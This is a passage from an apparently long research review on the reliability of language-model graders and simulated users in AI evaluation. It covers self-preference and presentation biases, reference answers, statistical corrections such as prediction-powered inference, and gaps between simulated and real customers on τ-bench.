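Graders can also favour answers that merely look informative. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examines graders that compare answers about images. On one benchmark, where the more informative-looking answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, graders were more than 65% accurate. When that share rose to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A grader with this bias can thus appear accurate because the more informative-looking answer happens to be the better one in most test pairs.

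Self-preference is a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. Early tests counted how often a model chose its own answer, but a strong model should often do so because its answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with objectively correct answers and found that much of the preference was justified. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) also separates justified from unjustified preference, but for summaries, using a panel of other models to decide which summary is better.

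That still leaves the votes for a grader's own wrong answers. These might reflect favouritism, or the question might simply be too hard for the grader to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the extra preference for its own answer counts as self-preference:

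$$\Delta = \Pr[\text{votes for its own wrong answer}] - \Pr[\text{votes for another model's wrong answer}].$$

On a set of reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time and for other models' wrong answers about 29% of the time, which leaves 6.5 points attributable to self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, difficulty in judging explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

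The remainder was not always small. On a collection of open-ended requests, it was about zero or negative for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, then rose from 4.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter version to 11.9 points for the 32-billion one. Three other models judged which answers were inferior, so their errors may have affected this pattern. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that self-preference will disappear as models improve.

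### The same graders on exams, plots and essays

A grader that is valid for one task may not be valid for another, even within the same subject. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared up to five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with human markers on work from physics courses. The table gives the range of rank correlations, which measure how closely a model's ordering of the work matches the human markers' ordering.

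| Work | Help given to the grader | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | None | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions | None | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same answers | Correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| The same answers | False solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 1,400 scientific plots | Scoring scale and the student's notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |
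| 55 scripts of five short essays | None | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same scripts | Marking guidance and marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |

The plots suited the graders because much of a plot's quality is visible in its axes, labels, units and scale. It is also fairly clear what a good exam answer should contain, even without a solution to compare it with. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the exam and textbook answers, so graders might do less well with real students' work.

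The near-zero correlations between model and human marks on the essays are weak evidence about whether the models can recognise a good essay, because the human marks are a very poor standard. Five experienced markers scored each script, and the average rank correlation between two of them was only 0.054. Yeadon and colleagues estimate the reliability of a single marker at 0.035. At that level, the average of five markers has a reliability of about 0.15, and even a perfect grader would correlate with that average at only about 0.39.

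With guidance and marked examples, the models' marks moved closer to the human average, but the models still didn't put the scripts in the same order as the human markers. On a 100-point scale, the gap between their combined mark and the human average fell from 13.4 points to 3.2. Two typical human markers differed by 6.8 points. The examples had shown the models what marks people usually give. A rough calculation from the spread of the human marks suggests that giving every script the same average mark would have produced an error of about 2.3 points.

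In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score one-sentence interpretations of interview excerpts. Its average scores for each tested model broadly followed human ratings, but its scores on individual excerpts diverged from them, particularly where the speaker's meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such scores to eliminate weak models, not to replace human judgment.

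### When reference answers and rubrics help

Giving the graders a correct solution reduced the error of every grader on the school and textbook questions. Claude's average error fell from 12% of the available marks to 6.5%, close to the 5.1% for individual human markers. Without a solution, all five models gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero, often because a wrong number looked plausible. With the solution, this happened with only two answers. But the number of fully correct answers that all five models gave zero rose from nine to twelve. Some of these answers differed from the solution only in rounding or phrasing.

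Graders made much larger errors when given a false solution than when given none. Yeadon and colleagues altered the correct solution, for example by changing a sign or a power of ten, and the graders' errors rose to between 22% and 38% of the available marks. The prompt instructed the graders to compare each answer with the solution and mark strictly, so part of the increase came from following instructions. In a capability evaluation, a mistake in the answer key would likewise count against the models that got the question right.

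Even a correct reference can mislead a grader if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked a grader to find errors in news summaries. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faulty and correct sentences, where 0.5 is chance. The grader scored 0.769 when it could read the original article. Adding a good human-written summary as a reference lowered its score to 0.618 and raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader treated facts missing from the reference summary as unsupported, even when they were in the article.

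For questions with a single correct answer, however, the reference answer raised the grader's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Some of that gain is easy to achieve because a correct answer repeats the reference, but the grader also caught 88% of the wrong answers.

Rubrics have more mixed effects. In another test by Kumar and colleagues, stating the requirements explicitly greatly reduced false complaints but did not help the grader find more errors. Access to the source text did help it find more. In a test of instruction-following, a list of 25 error types helped a grader catch more errors but raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

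Graders can also respond to a rubric's presentation. When Hassell and colleagues reordered a rubric without changing its content, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 15.9% of its MT-Bench scores by more than one point, compared with 4.0% when they repeated the original test. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, similarly concludes that graders don't reliably apply rubrics as formal decision rules.

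### Is grading easier than answering?

Defenders of model-based graders can reply that checking work is often easier than producing it. Someone who would fail an exam can still mark it with an answer key. On this view, a grader doesn't need to match the tested model's ability if it has explicit criteria and the evidence needed to apply them.

The results support this argument when the grader has information that settles the question. Kumar and colleagues asked three graders whether documents supported 1,100 claims. Balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents, even for Claude Opus 4.8, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The weakest grader with the documents did far better than the strongest without them, although their prices differed by a factor of at least ten.

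One of their examples shows why capability alone could not close this gap. A user asked how much it would cost to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved did not give enough information. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

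The case that graders respond to quality is weaker when the grader has no more information than the model it is grading. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96% on JudgeBench without reference answers, but it may have been able to solve most of the questions itself. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that harmful self-preference persisted particularly on questions the grader had answered badly, though longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it. Grading without reference answers therefore still depends partly on the grader's ability to answer the questions.

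Grading is not necessarily easier than answering, even when the grader has the same evidence. On one set of questions, Kumar and colleagues gave two models all the relevant background, and they answered 93% and 95% correctly. A grader with that background reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.852 when deciding whether answers were right. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, and the wrong answers in this collection were plausible, but a grader of capable models has to detect plausible wrong answers. The reference answer helped the grader more than the background did, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.919.

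## Can a small set of human judgments correct a grader's errors?

Evaluators can use an imperfect grader if they know how often it errs. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the tested model answers 60% of questions correctly. Out of 100 answers, the grader accepts 54 of the 60 correct ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 62%.

This score is only two points too high because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel at this level of accuracy. With the same grader, other models would be further off:

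| True accuracy | Score from the grader | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | +11 |
| 60% | 62% | +2 |
| 70% | 69% | −1 |
| 90% | 83% | −7 |

The grader overestimates the accuracy of models whose true accuracy is below about 67% and underestimates it for models above that. Because a correct answer is only 70 percentage points more likely to pass than a wrong one, the grader also shrinks every gap between models to 70% of its true size, so a 10-point lead looks like a 7-point lead.

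In general, if the grader accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy $\theta$ receives the score

$$g = a\,\theta + w\,(1-\theta).$$

The shrinking factor is $a - w$, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is the balanced accuracy from the previous section, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and perfect grading gives 1. The graders that Kumar and colleagues tested without documents had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, which would shrink a 10-point lead to at most about 1.7 points.

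### Working back from the error rates

Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{g - w}{a - w} = \frac{0.62 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} = 0.60.$$

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model-based graders. People label a calibration set of answers as correct or wrong, the grader marks the same answers, and the evaluator counts how often the grader accepted correct answers and how often it accepted wrong ones.

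Those counts are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected score less certain. If the grader marks $n$ answers from the tested model, and the calibration set contains $m_a$ correct and $m_w$ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(a-w)^2}\left[\frac{g(1-g)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_a} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{w(1-w)}{m_w}\right].$$

The first term comes from the limited number of graded answers and the other two from the limited calibration set. With 1,000 graded answers and 100 calibration answers of each kind, the model in the example gets a corrected score of 60%, with a 95% margin of 8 points either way. The uncorrected score has a margin of only 3 points, but that margin does not include the grader's errors. For the model that is right 90% of the time, the uncorrected score would be 83% plus or minus 2.3 points, a range that excludes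 the true 90%.

Lee and colleagues simulated this with a slightly more lenient grader, which accepted 30% of wrong answers. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few levels of true accuracy.

Grading more answers shrinks only the first term of the variance. Even with unlimited graded answers, the margin in the example would fall only from 8 points to 6.7. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 calibration labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but this example is unusually favourable because its corrected score is 0 and the part of the interval below 0 is cut off. When they applied the method to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, the average intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide. Intervals that wide can separate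 a good chatbot from a bad one, but not two leading models.

Dividing by $a - w$ causes more trouble when a grader can barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. With Mistral Large as the grader, $a - w$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but when Fiedler corrected each model's score with its own calibration set, the 95% interval for Gemma's lead ran from −64 to +53 points.

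### Would the human labels do better on their own?

An evaluator with 200 human labels could also skip the grader, have people mark 200 of the tested model's answers, and report the share that are correct. For the model that is right 60% of the time, this gives a margin of error of 6.8 points. The corrected grader, with 200 calibration labels and unlimited graded answers, gave 6.7 points, an improvement of only 0.1.

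Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats human labels alone. A grader that is equally good at recognising correct and wrong answers must get at least 85% of each right. This minimum applies when the tested model's accuracy is near 50%, and the requirement rises to about 93% for a model that is right 90% of the time. None of the seven graders they checked against this requirement met it on Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

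The correction does so poorly because it uses the calibration set only to estimate the grader's error rates. If the answers in that set are a random sample of the tested model's work, the human judgments of them also give a direct estimate of how often the model is right, which the correction does not use.

If a correction uses only the rates at which the grader accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, the calibration set can contain a different mix of correct and wrong answers from the test. An evaluator can therefore reuse an old set as long as both rates stay the same. The rates may change when the tested model changes, and the correction can then introduce errors of its own.

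### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines a small set of human labels with a larger set of model predictions. The method produces valid confidence intervals without any assumption about how the predictions were made, so the intervals remain valid even if the grader is biased, whatever the cause.

Suppose the grader marks 10,000 answers and passes 62% of them. People then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find 124 (62%) correct. The grader passes 128 (64%) of these 200, so its score on this sample is 2 points too high. Subtracting those 2 points from its score on the 10,000 answers gives an estimate that 60% of them are correct.

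The human labels alone would have given 62%. The grader's verdicts suggest that the tested model did slightly better on the 200 labelled answers than it usually does, because the pass rate was 64% on them and 62% on the rest. The method uses that difference to adjust the human result:

$$\hat\theta = \bar z_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{test}} - \bar g_{\text{cal}}).$$

Here $\bar z_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the calibration set that people marked correct, and $\bar g_{\text{cal}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{test}}$ are the grader's pass rates on the calibration set and on the other answers. The calculation above used $\lambda = 1$. A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is useless, $\lambda$ is 0 and the estimate is the human average. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 60.6% with a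 margin of 4.9 points, compared with 6.8 for the human labels alone.

This also makes the method more stable than the error-rate correction when the grader is poor. On Fiedler's biology questions, it estimated Gemma's lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24. Gemma was indeed ahead, but its true lead was 4.8 points, just outside the interval, and doubling the number of labels didn't fix this. With such a weak grader, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labelled questions, and these probably happened to favour Gemma.

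Evaluators sometimes adjust for a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, instead of collecting human labels. This can also remove score differences that reflect real quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), adjusting for length made a grader worse at finding the best machine-written summaries in one collection. Humans tended to score the longer summaries in that collection higher, with a correlation of 0.79 between length and quality. The same adjustment helped on a collection where length was unrelated to quality. An evaluator needs human judgments to know which situation applies.

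### How many labels a grader can save

The saving depends on how strongly the grader's verdicts correlate with the truth. If the grader has marked so many answers that $\bar g_{\text{test}}$ is known almost exactly, then with $n$ human labels the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_z^2 - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,g) + \lambda^2\sigma_g^2\right),$$

where $\sigma_z^2$ and $\sigma_g^2$ are the variances of the human and grader verdicts on single answers. This is smallest when $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(z,g)/\sigma_g^2$. Substituting that value leaves

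$$\frac{\sigma_z^2\,(1-\rho^2)}{n},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. Human labels alone would have a variance of $\sigma_z^2/n$. The grader therefore makes $n$ labels worth $n/(1-\rho^2)$, however many answers it marks.

A grader greatly reduces the number of human labels needed only if its correlation with the truth is very high. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels as useful as 133 labels without the grader, and 0.7 makes them as useful as 196. Making them as useful as 1,000 would take a correlation of about 0.95. The grader in the running example has a correlation of 0.71 when the tested model is right 60% of the time, which makes each label as useful as two. When the tested model is right 90% of the time, the correlation falls to 0.56 and each label is only as useful as 1.45, although the grader's error rates are the same.

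The same quantity explains why the error-rate correction was no more precise than the human judgments alone. With a random calibration set and unlimited grading, the correction's variance is $1/\rho^2$ times that of the tuned method. In the example, $\rho^2$ is almost exactly one half, so the correction has about twice the tuned method's variance, which cancels the benefit of using the grader.

High agreement with people guarantees neither a high correlation nor a high κ. If a tested model is right 90% of the time and a grader passes a random 90% of its answers, the grader and people agree on 82% of answers and the average score is exactly right. But the grader's correlation with the truth is 0, so it saves no human labels. The evaluator also cannot rely on the average score, because only human labels could show that it is right.

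To compare two systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, score both on the same inputs and take the difference in scores on each input. The share of human labels saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the human differences and the grader's differences. A grader's scores might track how hard each sentence is to translate but be a poor guide to which of two translations is better. Such a grader would correlate well with human scores for each system but save few labels in the comparison.

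Even a grader that usually prefers the worse translation can reduce the number of human labels needed, because the correlation is squared. People's verdicts show that the grader's preferences need reversing. Gao and colleagues tested the approach on six collections from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. On these collections, comparing systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs for each. Gao and colleagues also developed a test for small samples, where the usual confidence intervals can be unreliable.

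### Why a grader no better than the tested model saves at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels any such method could save when the tested model is at least as capable as the grader. Their theorem, which covers right-or-wrong verdicts, assumes that people label a random sample, the estimate is unbiased whatever errors the grader makes, and the method does not model how those errors depend on the question. Under these conditions, no method is more precise than tuned prediction-powered inference, so none can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than the factor $1/(1-\rho^2)$.

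Under the theorem, $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the grader's verdicts are correct at least 50% of the time but no more often than the tested model is right. The grader can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

To see why, suppose the tested model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the grader makes at least 10 mistakes. If the grader fails 7 of the 10 wrong answers, the 3 it passes account for only 3 of its mistakes, so the other 7 or more must be correct answers that it failed. The same arithmetic holds however many wrong answers the grader fails, so it always fails at least as many correct answers as wrong ones. When it fails an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong is therefore at most 50%.

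Of all graders that make 10 mistakes, the most informative would fail all 10 wrong answers and also 10 correct ones. That gives $\rho^2 = 0.44$ and makes each human label as useful as 1.8 labels without the grader. This factor approaches 2 only as the tested model's accuracy approaches 100%. If the model is right 60% of the time and the grader is no more accurate than the model, the factor cannot exceed 1.2.

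The saving in human labels can be much smaller if the tested model correctly answers every question the grader would. Suppose an evaluator uses a grader's answers as the key for 100 yes-or-no questions, and 80 of those answers are right. Model A gets those 80 questions right plus 5 more, and model B gets them right plus 15 more. When a model and the grader are both wrong, they give the same answer, so the model's answer is marked correct. Model A therefore scores 95 with 85 right answers, and model B scores 85 with 95 right answers, which reverses their ranking. Human labels can correct this, but Dorner and colleagues prove that in such cases each label used with the grader is worth at most 1.125 labels used alone.

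They also measured the correlations on two real benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, they used one model's answers as the key for marking another's. The best possible factor was below 2 except when leading models of the time marked Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. It was often well below 2, even when the grader was the stronger model. When GPT-4 graded MT-Bench answers, the factor came close to 2 for some tested models but never reached it.

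The factor rose consistently, but only a little, when the grader, Llama 3.1 405B, gave a probability for each answer instead of a plain verdict. It went slightly above 2 for the weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the grader.

### When the limit does not apply

The theorem does not apply when grading is substantially easier than answering. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version for this case. If the grader makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the tested model, where $\varepsilon$ is at most 1, the factor can be as high as $2/\varepsilon$. A factor of ten is possible only if the grader makes at most one fifth as many mistakes as the model.

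A grader that is more accurate than the tested model can allow a larger saving in human judgments, but doesn't guarantee it. In the running example, the grader makes 14 mistakes in 100 and the tested model makes 40. Those error rates would allow a saving of up to a factor of 5.7, but the actual factor is 2.

Human labels can be worth substantially more when the grader has reference answers. At the error rates of the grader that Kumar and colleagues supplied with reference answers, each human label would be worth about 3.5 labels used without a grader if the model being graded is right 60% of the time, and about 2.4 if it is right 90% of the time. But someone has to write the reference answers, and for a question at the edge of a model's ability, that may take as much work as labelling the model's answer.

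Dorner and colleagues mention that an evaluator might also get around the limit by training a specialised grader on plentiful data, or by choosing which answers people label instead of drawing them at random. The second method helped little in their tests. When they treated each MMLU subject separately, the factor stayed below 2 in all 57 subjects with GPT-4 marking Claude, a stronger model, and exceeded 2 in 6 subjects with Claude marking GPT-4.

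The limit also concerns the number of labels needed to measure accuracy without bias. An evaluator who only wants to rank models may need no correction if the grader's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this with an artificial answer key that was right 60% of the time and otherwise contained a random wrong answer, yet ranked the models on MMLU almost perfectly. Real graders with much higher accuracy ranked them less accurately because their errors affected some models more than others.

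### Simulated participants

Social scientists face a similar choice when they replace survey participants with language models. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to justify this. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated responses resemble human ones in some studies, then use simulations in related studies without adjusting the results. In statistical calibration, they also collect human responses in the new study and use them to estimate and remove the simulation's error. Prediction-powered inference is one way to do this.

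Heuristic validation can look convincing and still miss serious errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 published experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A researcher who checked only the successful experiments would have missed this discrepancy.

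Researchers can substitute a model's responses for human ones without adjustment only under two conditions. The first is that the model was not trained on the studies used to check it, or on similar studies to which the researchers want to generalise. Otherwise, the model may match human responses because it memorised them, and the check would overstate how well it predicts people. Researchers do not need this condition if they define the full set of relevant scenarios in advance and check a random sample, because the sample represents the whole set even if the model has memorised parts of it.

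The other condition, that the model's errors leave the quantity of interest unchanged, is much harder to establish. Suppose two political groups each donate 10 dollars on average, and a simulation predicts 11 for one group and 9 for the other. The overall average is right and each prediction is close, but the simulation shows a 2-dollar difference between the groups that doesn't exist. The same kind of error could occur in a capability evaluation if a simulated user were slightly more patient with one tested model than with another. Hullman and colleagues cite simulated data in which labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

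To confirm this condition for a new study, a researcher would already need the human results. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider heuristic validation suitable for exploration, such as choosing which experiment to run with people, but not for confirming a hypothesis.

A grader's rate of agreement with the truth can support conclusions about large differences between models, though it seems insufficient for small ones. If a grader is right about 85% of each model's answers, its estimate of either model's accuracy is off by at most 15 points. It will therefore always rank two models correctly when their true accuracies differ by more than 30 points. This guarantee requires the 85% to hold for the models being compared, which a check on other models does not establish. Leading models often differ by only 2 points, and guaranteeing the correct ranking would then require more than 99% agreement.

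Calibration needs weaker conditions. The human sample must come from the same population as the simulated cases, or the researcher must know how to reweight it. The model must not have been trained on the human responses used to correct it. The sample must also be large enough to estimate the error well, because the guarantee holds only on average and the estimate from any one sample can be misleading.

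So far the gains have been small. One study combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, which gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions alone. In another, which used 100 human responses from large social surveys, the gain was up to 14%. By the formula above, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of only about a third between simulated and human responses.

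Better models may raise that figure, but Hullman and colleagues doubt it can rise much, because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions. They expect more from models that label text, a task on which human raters disagree less. They also ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to estimate the error would be just as satisfied with that data alone.

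This question matters more for simulated users because a person must hold a whole conversation with the tested model for each calibration case. If simulated conversations predicted the outcomes of real ones only as well as in the moral-dilemma study, then no matter how many an evaluator added to 200 real conversations, the estimate would be only about as precise as one from 226 real conversations alone.

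## Do results with simulated users predict results with real people?

An evaluator who cannot run 200 real conversations has to rely on earlier comparisons between simulated users and people. Researchers can compare behaviour, to see whether simulated users write and react as people do, or results, to see whether the tested model scores the same with both.

In *Sim4IA-Bench*, Kruff, Kreutz and colleagues (2025) compare simulated users with real ones only on their behaviour. They collected 160 sessions from CORE, a search engine for academic papers, and invited research teams to build simulators that predict a searcher's next query. A prediction scores well if it means nearly the same as the real query or brings up the same documents. These scores help a developer improve a simulator, but they don't show whether a search engine would earn the same score with simulated searchers as with real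 ones, which is what an evaluator needs to know.

### 451 people in the customer's place

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports both comparisons for the same simulators. In the study, 451 people in the United States played the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks (115 retail and 50 airline). Three separate groups each covered every task once, which gave 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the tested model. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 simulated users, most of them ordinary chat models prompted to play the customer.

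They combined the comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\right].$$

The four $D$ scores measure how closely the simulator's behaviour matches people's. $D_1$ covers style, such as length and politeness, and $D_2$ covers how much information the user gives and how early. $D_3$ covers uncertainty and clarifying questions, and $D_4$ covers signs of frustration, accusation or a change of approach. Each is the average of several feature scores. A feature with the value $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people scores $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained a politeness marker, compared with 15.3% of people's turns, so this feature scores 48.

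ECE, short for expected calibration error, compares results. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and measured how far the tested model's success rate with the simulator, $s_b$, was from its rate with people, $h_b$, in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b w_b\,|s_b - h_b|,$$

where $w_b$ is the share of tasks in band $b$. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the service matched the participants' answers.

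The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of participants, compared with each other, scored 92.7. People were much terser than the simulators. 29% of their turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In one retail task, a participant asked for a name and zip code typed only those, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished the same task in three turns.

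GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with real people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators and reached 77.8% with the most favourable ones. Because most of these simulators overestimate success, averaging the results from several of them would not remove the error.

The researchers attribute the higher rates to simulated customers being cooperative, volunteering information and staying calm when the tested model makes mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying one behaviour at a time. Some of the gap may also come from participants misreading their instructions, since real customers have no script to misread. However, the researchers used GPT-5 to discard conversations with poor role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a person considered acceptable. If it tended to reject unusual but honest behaviour,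 the remaining conversations would make people look more like the simulators than they are.

A simulator's score on the index is a poor guide to whether it gives the right success rate. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth of 31 on the index but had an ECE of 17.2 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked fourth from the bottom but had the lowest ECE, 8.1 points, which is as small as the difference between the groups of participants. The difference in ECE between these two simulators changes the index by only 1.5 points. Across all 31 simulators, the rank correlation between the average of the four behaviour scores and the accuracy of the success rates is about 0.13.

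Noise explains part of this weak relationship. Most of the ECE values lie between 8 and 14 points, and they typically vary by two or three points depending on which group of participants is used as the reference. Even so, an evaluator who chose the simulator with the most lifelike behaviour would have had little reason to expect more accurate success rates.

### Telling the simulator to be more human

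The researchers also tried to close the gap with a better prompt. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors, then compared this prompt with the standard one on 50 tasks.

| Share of turns, unless stated otherwise | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness marker | 11% | 44% | 28% |
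| Share of all the user's words that come in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotion or frustration | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |

The new prompt made the simulator's politeness and pace of giving information more like people's, but it also made the simulator hesitate too much and show less frustration. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the ECE rose from 18 to 29 points. This was one prompt for one model, so a better prompt might still work. But the result shows why evaluators need to compare a simulated user with people again after adding human-sounding instructions.

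### Which people?

The choice of simulated user can affect a score as much as the choice of tested model. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with a second copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two laboratories using different simulated customers could therefore report scores about 9 points apart for the same model.

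They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had selected these by running each task five times with a simulated customer and choosing three tasks at each success rate (0%, 20%, and so on up to 100%), so the average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States it was 45.2%, which seems close.

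Larger errors on different groups of tasks partly cancel in the average. GPT-4o succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it never succeeded with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 15.1 points. The error in the overall score could therefore be much larger with a different mix of easy and hard tasks.

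Some of the discrepancy on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the tasks were chosen. An agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task has a 44% chance of failing it five times in a row ($0.85^5 \approx 0.44$), so even new runs with the same simulated customer would probably have produced some successes. Task selection cannot explain the fall from 60% to 39%. GPT-4o averaged about 68% over all the retail tasks, so new runs on the tasks behind the 60% figure would more likely have raised that rate than lowered it.

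The simulated customer also represented some groups better than others. Within the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group they recruited in all four countries.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | ECE (points) | GPT-4o's success rate |
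|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

With about 40 people in each group, chance would produce an ECE of 7 or 8 points, so the differences between India, Kenya and Nigeria mean little. The difference between the two American groups is better supported. Across all ages, GPT-4o succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, with an ECE of 11.7 points, and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), with an ECE of 20.3 points. The gap in success remained after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), although only 22 people in that age group spoke AAVE.

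Simple measures of behaviour would not have shown this difference. The two American groups wrote almost the same number of words per turn (12.6 and 12.4) and were polite in a similar share of turns (19.1% and 19.7%). But GPT-4o took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version, in 25.2% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.0% with the other group. The study does not establish why these rates differed.

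Seshadri and colleagues tried two adjustments to the simulated customer, and each lowered the ECE for some groups but raised it for others. Telling the customer to be less polite lowered the ECE by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a name and home city from the relevant country lowered the ECE by 7.9 points for India, raised it by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed it for Nigeria.

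They also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulated customer to see who was at fault. In the failures with people, they blamed the customer alone in 62% and GPT-4o alone in 24%. In the simulated failures, they blamed the customer alone in 40% and GPT-4o alone in 49%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would thus see mostly the tested model's mistakes and miss many of the misunderstandings that arise with people.

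### Patients who leave things out

Simulated users did much worse at predicting results in a study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine having medical problems described to them. Participants had to name the conditions they considered relevant and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used their normal sources, mostly web searches.

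Bean and colleagues also gave the descriptions directly to the three models. Later they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructing it to act as a patient without medical knowledge and to consult the same models.

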